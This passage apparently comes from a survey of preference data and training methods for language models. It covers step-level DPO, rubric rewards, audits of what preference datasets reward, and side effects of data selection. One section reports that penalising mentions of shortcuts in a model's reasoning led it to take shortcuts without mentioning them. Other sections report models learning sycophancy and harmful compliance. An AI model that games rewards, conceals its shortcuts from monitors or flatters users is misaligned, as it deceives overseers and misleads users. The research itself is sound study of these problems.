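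*PRO-Step* (2026) builds pairs of chosen and rejected steps for tasks in which a model searches for documents before it answers. Its labels agreed well with a stronger model's on answer steps ($\kappa$ = 0.82), moderately on searches (0.52), and at close to chance on reasoning steps (0.12). Reasoning steps were judged on whether they added useful new information, which is harder to judge than whether an answer is correct. These steps made up only 0.4 per cent of the chosen steps and 4.2 per cent of the rejected ones, so their poor labels had little influence on training, but a model could also learn little about reasoning from the pairs.

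Two methods avoid the search for the first error. *Step-Controlled DPO* creates rejected solutions that start to go wrong at a step the researchers pick in advance. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses a reward model to score every step, so training does not depend on a single one.

### What training on steps changed

Lai and colleagues compared Step-DPO with ordinary DPO on 5,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test.

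| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

The test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The advantage over DPO is therefore uncertain for the smaller model and modest for the larger one. The source of the chosen steps also seemed to matter a little. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.1 per cent when GPT-4 wrote the corrections and 55.8 per cent when the model wrote its own. *GPO* (2025), which focuses training on the steps that most affect the outcome, reports higher scores than ordinary DPO throughout, with gains of about 1 to 7 points.

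Lai and colleagues' test counts only final answers, so it does not show whether the reasoning steps became sounder. Mang and colleagues tested this more directly, using reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each of about 9,000 problems, with items targeting faults the researchers had listed. One item, for example, required each step to follow from the previous ones. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict the score, from 0 to 10, that Gemini would give a solution under its rubric. They then trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rewarding one according to these scores and the other for correct final answers.

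The researchers had each model attempt the 2024 AIME problems 1,024 times and counted the problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution. The share was 62.6 per cent after training with rubric scores and 26.7 per cent after training with answer checks. One success in 1,024 attempts is enough for a problem to count, so a typical attempt may have improved much less. Across the tests, the number of solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and the number with neglected conditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions having more places for mistakes.

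Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged which solutions were sound, so the results could partly reflect its biases. Human experts largely agreed with its judgements. Mang and colleagues found no sign that it favoured the model trained on rubrics, but they could not separate the effect of the rubrics from that of using a strong model as teacher. Of the solutions to which the small reward model gave full marks, 17.6 per cent were unsound.

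### Scoring the written reasoning

A reasoning model usually writes out its thoughts before answering. Developers read these thoughts, or have another model read them, to check whether the model solved the task properly or took a shortcut, such as writing a program that returns the values its tests expect. If training penalises thoughts that mention a shortcut, the model can earn a better score by dropping the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

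*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning. Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

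If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who monitored training by searching for the terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the thoughts probably caused the decline in mentions.

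Preference pairs can create the same pressure. Suppose two responses take the same shortcut, but only one mentions it in the reasoning. A rater who reads the reasoning may reject that response. The pair then favours not mentioning the shortcut and teaches nothing about avoiding shortcuts. Judging only the final program would avoid penalising the admission, but would still reward shortcuts that pass the tests.

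The risk is smaller when the steps are part of the answer, because a reader of a mathematical solution needs valid steps whatever process produced them. Rubric training may have taught Mang and colleagues' model to write a proper derivation for an answer it had already recalled. The derivation would still make the solution more useful, but it would not show how the model found the answer. A developer who wants to keep the reasoning as evidence of how the model finds answers can apply step criteria to the solution the user sees and leave the private reasoning unscored.

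### Instructions that code can check

Programs can also check many instructions about form. A user might ask for a description of a kettle in at most 50 words and two paragraphs, without the word "cheap". A program can count the words and paragraphs and search for the forbidden word.

A developer can also build pairs by breaking one requirement at a time. For example, the developer can take a 48-word description that meets all three requirements and add a harmless sentence that brings it to 60 words. The two versions have the same facts and tone, so the pair mainly teaches the model about length.

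But if every such pair breaks a maximum, the shorter response always wins, and a model can learn to be brief without reading the limit. Using the same two responses with opposite instructions prevents this:

| Instruction | 48-word response | 60-word response |
|---|---|---|
| Use at most 50 words | Chosen | Rejected |
| Use at least 55 words | Rejected | Chosen |

To get both pairs right, the model has to take the instruction into account.

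Code checks catch only the problems that someone has written a test for. For example, two paragraphs that each consist of the word "Kettle" would pass all three tests. Even a countable requirement may need interpretation, since one program might count "stainless-steel" as one word and another as two. No simple program can decide whether the description is friendly, accurate or likely to help a buyer.

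Checklists can combine checks by code with checks by an LLM judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduces *WildChecklists*, a dataset of 130,000 instructions, each with a generated checklist. An LLM judge scores responses on the checklist, and a program also checks the items that code can test. The researchers used the combined scores to rank responses for preference tuning of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The model improved on all three tests of instruction-following (IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench). It also improved on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use general chat prompts, so there is no sign that following instructions more closely made its answers worse. Checklist quality may partly explain why the results differ from those of He and colleagues' study, in which questions written by a smaller Llama model lowered the average score.

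Whoever writes the checklist decides what training can reward. If the checklist for the kettle covers length, format and tone but not capacity, a response that gets the capacity wrong can still win every comparison.

### From pairs to direct rewards

By 2026, much of this work had moved from preference pairs to reinforcement learning with the checks as direct rewards. A program that can test an answer or a constraint gives each response a score by itself, so developers no longer need to match it with a worse one. Pairs can also waste information. Suppose a request has five requirements, and four responses meet 5, 4, 3 and 1 of them. A rule that pairs the best with the worst uses only two of the responses. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each score with the group's average, here 3.25:

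| Requirements met | Difference from the average | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.75 | Strongly encouraged |
| 4 | +0.75 | Encouraged |
| 3 | −0.25 | Slightly discouraged |
| 1 | −2.25 | Strongly discouraged |

Direct rewards also keep the data current. Reinforcement learning scores new responses from the model throughout training, whereas a fixed set of pairs contains mistakes that the model may no longer make. Pang and colleagues' method was partway towards reinforcement learning because it generated and checked new solutions before each round, and it gained from them.

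*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to infer from each preference pair a checklist of what a good response should consider, such as the user's intent or a trade-off between two goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's thinking for meeting the checklist, alongside rewards for the outcome and the format. This extends direct rewards to questions that have no single right answer. Because the checklist reward is based on the written reasoning, a model could learn to list the expected considerations without using them.

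*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to learned judges of reasoning steps on similar grounds. Rewards based on a known answer had removed the need for a reward model that the trained model could learn to game, and a learned judge of steps brings that problem back. The paper instead proposes that a program check each step against the declared types of its inputs and outputs. This is harder to game, but a check on types alone would accept "12 + 5 = 18", because 18 is a number.

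Direct rewards do not solve the problem of wrong steps leading to right answers either. Mang and colleagues found their six kinds of fault in a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, without preference pairs. A reward of 1 for the right answer reinforces all of solution B, including the wrong price and the wrong sum.

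## Statistical audits of what preference datasets reward

A statistical audit examines a finished preference dataset directly, whereas a training experiment shows what a model learned from it. Researchers look for features that are more common in winning responses than in losing ones. They can find preferences that no rubric mentions, such as a liking for numbered lists. These may be rater errors, legitimate tastes, or proxies for a quality that nobody measured.

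### From pairs to weights

An auditor first describes each response by features, such as its length, whether it contains a list, or how truthful an LLM judge thinks it is. The next step is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the difference in features:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \sum_i w_i\,\big(f_i(A) - f_i(B)\big)$$

Here $f_i(A)$ is the value of feature $i$ in response A, and $w_i$ is the regression's weight for that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a weighted sum of named features in place of the reward model's score. A positive weight means responses with more of the feature win more often when the other measured features are equal.

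Auditors often report a weight as an odds ratio, $e^{w_i}$, which is the number by which one extra unit of the feature multiplies the odds of winning (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing). Suppose two responses are alike except that one contains a phrase with an odds ratio of 1.37. The phrase raises that response's odds from 1 to 1.37, so it wins 1.37/2.37, or about 58 per cent of the time, instead of half. If the response already had a 70 per cent chance of winning without the phrase, adding it would raise that to about 76 per cent.

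An odds ratio above 1 does not show that raters liked the phrase. In this invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, exactly one response in each pair contains it:

| More careful response | Pairs | Wins for the response with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the phrase | 400 | 300 |
| Neither | 400 | 200 |
| The one without the phrase | 200 | 50 |

In 1,000 pairs where only one response contains a given phrase, that response wins 550 times, an odds ratio of 1.22. But it wins half the time when the two responses are equally careful. The raters rewarded care, and careful responses used the phrase more often. Adding care to the regression would bring the phrase's odds ratio down to 1, but auditors can adjust only for qualities that someone has measured. A model trained on these pairs could still pick up the phrase, because it is more common among the chosen responses.

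### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's choices encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these comparisons predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices correctly, compared with about 72 per cent for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

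Matching the user's views and being truthful both made a response more likely to be preferred. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, even when the researchers left out part of the data or one of the other features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some of these checks. Because the weights add up, agreeing with the user could partly offset the penalty for a false response.

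The two weights are hard to compare. GPT-4 judged truthfulness by reading the responses, without looking anything up, and random errors in a feature usually make its weight look smaller than it is. The agreement feature is also broad, because GPT-4 had to say which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". Its weight therefore covers both giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe, which is helpful, and praising a bad poem that the user is proud of, which is sycophantic.

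Sharma and colleagues tested harmful agreement separately. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared responses that agreed with responses that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

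These comparisons were difficult because each agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, and the crowdworkers could not search the internet. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95 per cent figure may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. The result for explained corrections is better evidence that some of the reward for agreement is an error.

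### Finding features without a fixed list

Sharma and colleagues chose their features before the analysis, so they could not discover a preference outside that list. Inverse Constitutional AI, the method Bell and colleagues criticised, avoids this limit by inferring principles from the choices themselves. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) introduced it in a paper of the same name to compress a dataset into a short list of principles that an LLM judge can use to reconstruct the original choices.

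The method gives a model one labelled pair at a time and prompts it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. An LLM judge then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records which response the principle favours, or that the principle does not apply. The method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs or that are wrong more often than right, and ranks the rest by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones.

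To test whether principles extracted from preference data can help a model reconstruct the labels, Findeis and colleagues reversed a set of human preferences, marking the worse response in each pair as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels by default, and with 66 per cent when it followed principles extracted from just 65 of the pairs. Extracted principles did not improve agreement with the original labels, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of those labels. Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence about the raters' reasons, since several different lists of principles can fit the same choices equally well.

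Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features in the text before they consider the labels. They turn each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with only about four active in a typical pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if a second model can use it to recognise the feature in other pairs. Finally, they regress the labels on the features, holding the difference in length constant.

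The steps before the regression already show which preferences a dataset can measure. Raters for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four deliberately diverse responses, which differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. The PRISM labels can therefore reveal little about preferences between such options, however carefully people chose.

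On average across five datasets, the features recovered about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. They recovered 93 per cent for LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena) but only 30 per cent for HH-RLHF, where most of what drove raters' choices remains unexplained. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. Their method can detect that raters prefer confident answers, but it can hardly be used to check whether those answers were right.

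The researchers compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features for each dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI's written principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question directly and specifically. When the researchers combined both sets of features in one regression, each set still included significant predictors, so neither method makes the other redundant.

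### Length and formatting

Length is the best-known feature that preference data reward. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that much of the measured gain from preference training comes from longer responses, and that raters and reward models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis.

Findeis and colleagues used their method to look for such preferences. They generated 400 principles, picked out those that suggested a bias, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows the share of pairs to which each principle applied and, among those, how often it correctly predicted the preferred response.

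| Choose the response that... | Chatbot Arena: applies, correct | PRISM: applies, correct |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 97.1%, 57.1% | 96.9%, 57.7% |
| has a numbered list | 45.5%, 62.3% | 17.7%, 71.6% |
| puts neutrality above information | 10.2%, 40.8% | 46.2%, 58.0% |
| is overly general and vague | 9.6%, 26.8% | 23.1%, 26.1% |

A numbered list predicts the preferred response more accurately than length does, but length applies to far more pairs. In every 100 PRISM pairs, choosing the longer response gives about 15 more correct predictions than wrong ones, while choosing the response with a numbered list gives about 8 more. But the wording of the first principle exaggerates the problem. It cannot be true that almost every pair contains an "overly lengthy" response, so the judge was probably just picking the longer one. The result therefore shows that people tended to prefer longer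 responses, which may have contained more useful information, not that they liked padding.

Findeis and colleagues tested each principle separately, so their results leave open that lists might win only because responses with lists are longer. Movva and colleagues held length constant and still found that formatting had a strong effect. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points, more than any other feature.

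Much of this looks like legitimate taste. One Community Alignment annotator explained that a list made it easier to follow the stages of a planned bicycle tour. But lists divided the annotators more than any other feature, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred paragraphs. Findeis and colleagues found a similar split in PRISM, where the choices they examined from one regional group favoured concise responses and those from another often favoured more detailed descriptions. Standard preference training combines everyone's choices into one score, so a model learns the majority's taste as if it were a measure of quality.

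### Refusals, doubt and off-topic answers

Some other features Movva and colleagues found are harder to defend as matters of taste. For each one, the table shows how much it changed a response's predicted win rate, with length held constant, and one plausible interpretation.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in points | Plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | Error, if the request was harmful |
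| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | Stand-in for being off topic |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | Stand-in for unhelpfulness, or error if the doubt was justified |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | Taste |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | Taste suited to a forum |

The sustainability result is the most surprising, because three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators describe themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. The pairs suggest that the annotators objected to unrequested advice rather than to environmentalism. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice on choosing a host that runs on renewable energy. The annotators were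 probably right to reject these answers, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

The preference against expressed uncertainty in HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. If one response to an easy question expresses uncertainty and the other answers it, a rater should prefer the answer. But a model trained on many such pairs may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether. The audit cannot measure how often the uncertainty was justified, because that would require checking the facts and determining what each model could reliably answer.

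The refusal result on LMArena is the clearest error. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that one response had correctly refused a harmful or sexual request while the other had complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. They may have been choosing what they had asked for, so these choices are errors only by the standard of a developer who wants a safe model. A second feature, avoiding sexual descriptions, lowered the win rate by 14 points. To check that it was not just another sign of refusal, the researchers reran the regression without the pairs that contained an explicit refusal, 8.8 per cent of the dataset, and the effect did not change.

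They then reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would score 25. Its scores on the other parts, including mathematics and instruction-following, did not change significantly.

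Yeh and Li, by contrast, got worse results from reversing disputed labels than from removing the pairs. The results may differ because the researchers chose pairs differently. Many of Yeh and Li's pairs had two poor responses, while Movva and colleagues reversed only pairs with a specific fault, in which the rejected response was usually the one a developer would want. Movva and colleagues did not train a reward model with those pairs removed, so their result does not show that reversing them was better than removing them. They also did not train a language model on the corrected data.

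### Why models write "rather than"

Zamaraeva and colleagues traced the phrase "rather than" from published papers back to preference data, after noticing it while reviewing papers on natural language processing. The phrase appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in 1,821 papers from 2026. When GPT-6-sol wrote new papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers, it used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals. The older GPT-4o used it no more than the human authors had.

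Two of the researchers then judged 1,000 examples without knowing which papers they came from. Each found at most 2 per cent of the 2019 uses annoying, but for the 2026 uses the figures were 12 per cent for one and 8 per cent for the other. They rarely agreed on which uses were annoying, but a typical 2026 paper uses the phrase so often that about half of the papers probably contain a use that would annoy either of them. The annoying uses tended to disparage the alternative, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts", while others rejected a claim that nobody had made.

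Zamaraeva and colleagues tested whether preference data reward the phrase by recording whether it occurred in the chosen and rejected responses of each pair in four datasets. They did the same for related phrases and controlled for length, since a longer response is more likely to contain any given phrase. The table gives the odds ratios.

| Dataset (rater) | rather than | instead of | not X but Y | X, not Y | not only X but Y |
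|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (people) | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 (people) | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.39 |

The phrase "rather than" raised a response's odds of winning in three of the four datasets, and raised them most in the two that people had labelled. The phrase may be a proxy for quality here. A response that tells a baker to use baking soda rather than baking powder draws a useful distinction, and a rater may choose it for that reason. The regression controls only for length, so its estimate for the phrase includes the effect of any precision or expertise that tends to accompany it.

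The odds ratios also don't match the changes in published papers very well. HelpSteer3's annotators slightly favoured "instead of" over "rather than", but "instead of" became about a third less common in papers between 2019 and 2026. Either the preference data behind commercial models differ from these four datasets, or something else caused the change.

A second test better isolates the effect of the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from the papers and scored each with four Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, first as written and then without the "rather than" clause. All four models scored the originals higher on average. But replacing the clause with one of the same length that made no contrast kept between 54 and 70 per cent of the gain. More than half of the apparent preference for "rather than" therefore came from having more text in that place. Each sentence had only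 one replacement, so the remainder could come from the contrast or from the particular content of the clause.

The third test examines whether honesty instructions cause differences in wording. It can show cause because Cui and colleagues assigned the principles in UltraFeedback at random within each source of prompts, so a consistent difference in wording must come from the instruction. The table compares responses written under three principles with those written under the helpfulness principle. The calibration principle told models to state how confident they were.

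| Principle | rather than | instead of | not X but Y | not only X but Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Truthfulness | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

These odds ratios measure how often models used a phrase, not how often responses containing it were preferred. If 10 per cent of the responses written under the helpfulness principle contained "not X but Y", an odds ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 13 per cent did under the honesty principle. Asking models in general terms to be honest made them correct or disown claims more often and amplify them less. Asking them to state their confidence did not have this effect, although that request is closer to UltraFeedback's definition of honesty.

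Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that models learn such phrases as an easy way to appear careful. A rater comparing two short responses may give credit for one disclaimer, but cannot see how tiresome the habit becomes over a whole paper. On this account, models could learn a bad habit even if every label is reasonable. Removing pairs that contain the phrase might not help, because other wording can serve the same purpose. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers in response to a review, it used "rather than" less and "X, not Y" more, although it seldom swapped one for the other within the same sentence.

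The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The honesty experiment used models from 2023 answering general questions, and its effect on "rather than" was small. It also tested instructing a model to be honest when it writes, which may work differently from training it to be honest. Even within UltraFeedback, the evidence supports only part of the argument. The honesty instruction produced more "not X but Y", but the GPT-4 judge, which rated honesty among other things, slightly disfavoured responses that contained it.

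The researchers also measured how often the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 used "rather than" at successive stages of training. If preference training caused the habit, the phrase should become more common after DPO. In papers the model wrote from 2026 abstracts, the rate was 0.44 per 1,000 words after SFT, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 in the final model. In papers it wrote from 2019 abstracts, the rates were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04. The model used the phrase fewer than 30 times at each stage, so the test could have missed a small increase. But the results give no sign that the odds ratio of 1.09 in Tülu 3's own preference data led to the habit.

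## Tests of side effects and attempts to predict them

An audit can show that winning responses tend to be longer or more agreeable, but not whether a model trained on them will change in the same way. To find out, researchers train a model on selected data and then measure behaviour that the selection criteria did not cover. Some of these experiments use preference pairs, and others use plain examples, each with a prompt and one response for the model to imitate, as in SFT. The model learns mainly from the difference between the two responses in a pair, but from everything in the response of a plain example, so a result for one kind of data may not hold for the other.

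### How unintended concepts enter the reward

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) study preference pairs. They treat the single reward for a response as a sum of scores for separate concepts:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i \log c_i(x,y)$$

Here $c_i(x,y)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how clearly response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows concept $i$, such as accuracy or flattery. In the derivation of DPO, the best model multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. This factor then becomes a product with one term for each concept.

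Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give response A or response B. A scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.9 for flattery, while B scores 0.4 and 0.3. Training multiplies the odds of A by 2 for accuracy and by 3 for flattery, so A becomes six times as likely as B. A developer who cared only about accuracy would want just the factor of 2, but the reward doesn't separate intended effects from unintended ones, so the model also learns to flatter.

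To find such concepts in real data, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, as Movva and colleagues did in their audit. They applied it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as the model processed Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. They looked for groups of features that were stronger in chosen responses than in rejected ones, then trained the model with DPO and checked whether its responses had changed accordingly. For features measured across the whole dataset, the differences between chosen and rejected responses explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how the model's responses changed. For features tied to one kind of prompt, they explained 58 per cent. Many of those kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for other prompts.

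The search also found pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests more often than the SFT model had, and the same happened in three other models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one example, the SFT model refuses and redirects the user, while the DPO model largely follows the request and adds disclaimers. Many of Dolci's labels depend only on which model wrote each response, so a compliant answer can win without any rater considering its safety. The DPO models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, so training seems to have made them more compliant in general.

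### Four ways to keep a trait out

To compare remedies, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in the data: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance and a habit of bringing up goblins. They rewrote the responses to 5 per cent of the prompts in Dolci's SFT data to show a trait. For 5 per cent of the prompts in the preference data, they wrote a new pair in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The model picked up all five traits. In the goblin experiment, half of its responses to a general test suite discussed goblins.

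| Remedy | What changes during training | Effect on the planted traits |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | Training skips the tokens that show the trait | Less reliable for broad traits |
| Naming the trait in the prompt | The prompt asks for the trait | Large reduction in most cases |
| Steering activations | The researchers shift the model's internal activations towards the trait | Large reduction in most cases |
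| Correcting the reward | The researchers subtract a score for the trait from the reward | Large reduction in most cases |

A developer can help prevent a trait by asking for it during training. A model instructed to be cheerful is already likely to give the cheerful response, so it has to change little to prefer that response. When the developer removes the instruction after training, most of the cheerfulness disappears. Steering works similarly, but changes the model's activations instead of adding an instruction.

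Filtering did worse because it was applied to single tokens. A filter can skip the few words that mention goblins, but overconfidence can be spread across a whole response. Testing the removal of whole examples would have been uninformative, since the researchers knew which ones they had planted.

Correcting the reward means replacing $r$ with $r - \lambda \log c_u$, where $u$ is the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In the example above, setting $\lambda$ to 1 for flattery leaves A twice as likely as B, which is what the developer wanted. Setting it to 2 multiplies the odds of A by two thirds, so training now discourages flattery.

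This extra strength helped with the real problem in Dolci, where correcting the reward was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can remove data that train the model to comply, but it can't make the model refuse more than the remaining data train it to. Naming the trait in the prompt didn't consistently help, and the researchers dropped it from this test. Steering towards refusal worked poorly on the chosen responses and better on the rejected ones, where the data were training the model not to refuse.

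The remedies are less precise when concepts overlap, because summing their scores treats them as independent. Bhalla and colleagues tried to correct one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, tables or emojis. Most versions of the correction also reduced the other habits, since a detector for bold text often responded to heavy formatting in general. Corrections using detectors built from the sparse autoencoder affected the other habits less, but also removed less of the targeted one.

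Behaviours tied to particular prompts were even harder to reduce. DPO on Dolci made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model more likely to write questionable fan fiction, recognise the benchmark a question came from, invent links to resources on sensitive topics and flatter users who asked about speculative physics. The best remedy for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

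On broader tests of sycophancy, the SFT model already scored high and DPO changed the score only slightly. Other researchers found a much larger change in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but the models and tests differ, so it is unclear how much Dolci increases sycophancy in general.

### Selecting plain examples for quality

*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) reports that choosing plain examples can also change behaviour that is not among the selection criteria. The researchers started with about 300,000 examples of conversation, mathematics, code and safety refusals. They used each selection rule to pick 10 per cent of this pool, measured in tokens, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection without any preference training.

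The quality rule ranked examples by criteria such as clarity, completeness and grammar. The loss rule chose examples that the model predicted poorly, and the diversity rule chose examples from many topics. The fourth rule, the researchers' own, also favoured high-scoring examples but kept the proportions of long answers, refusals and other features close to those in the full pool.

| Selection rule | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average length in tokens | Sycophancy errors |
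|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4% |
| Quality with fixed proportions | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2% |

The quality rule gave the best task score, but it made answers 12 per cent longer than random selection did and increased refusals of harmless requests by half. The truthfulness score rose only slightly, from 42.1 to 42.8. The loss rule came within a point of the quality rule's task score, but the resulting model's refusal rate for harmful requests was 8.2 percentage points lower.

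The selected data partly explain the changes. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the quality selection as in the full pool, refusal phrases 1.47 times, and agreement with the user's premise 1.22 times. Across the four non-random rules, models trained on a higher share of long answers gave longer responses, and models trained on a higher share of agreement were more sycophantic. The pattern was weaker for refusals. Refusal phrases were also 1.25 times as common in the loss rule's selection as in the pool, yet the model trained on that selection refused fewer harmful requests. How common a feature is in the selected data therefore does not always predict even the direction of the change.

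The exact figures may be unreliable. Zeng and colleagues trained three models for each rule but report the variation between them only for the task score. Their overall measure of change, which divides each shift by the variation between randomly selected runs, is 0.42 for the loss rule and 0.36 for the quality rule. If the measure weights all behaviours equally, values this low would mean that every shift was smaller than the normal variation between runs, which conflicts with their description of the shifts as reproducible.

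Changes were largest when the rules kept the least data. For the quality rule, the overall measure of change was 0.52 when it kept 1 per cent of the pool and 0.25 when it kept 25 per cent. Fixing the proportions reduced the change at every size, but it also preserves any bias in the pool, so a selection from an overly agreeable pool will be overly agreeable too.

These results do not apply directly to preference pairs. Selecting pairs with long chosen responses does not necessarily teach a model to write longer responses if the rejected ones are just as long. But filtering SFT data for quality can change the model that preference training starts from.

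### Predicting side effects from the data

Training a model on every candidate dataset is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict side effects before training. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, is a difficult test case. For example, when a model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name owls as its favourite animal.

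*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether side effects could be predicted from plain examples of this kind. Models instructed to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, the UK or New York City generated the examples, and people and language models removed any that seemed related to the subject. GPT-4o then looked for the bias, using a prompt that explained how subliminal learning works, named the bias and listed possible signs, such as an optimistic tone or talk of free markets. It still detected nothing in any of the four datasets, and neither did a keyword search.

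The researchers' own method, which doesn't require reading the text, runs the untrained model on the examples and averages its internal activations. It then adds this average to the activations while the model answers test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each subject as its favourite.

| Subject | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
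| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

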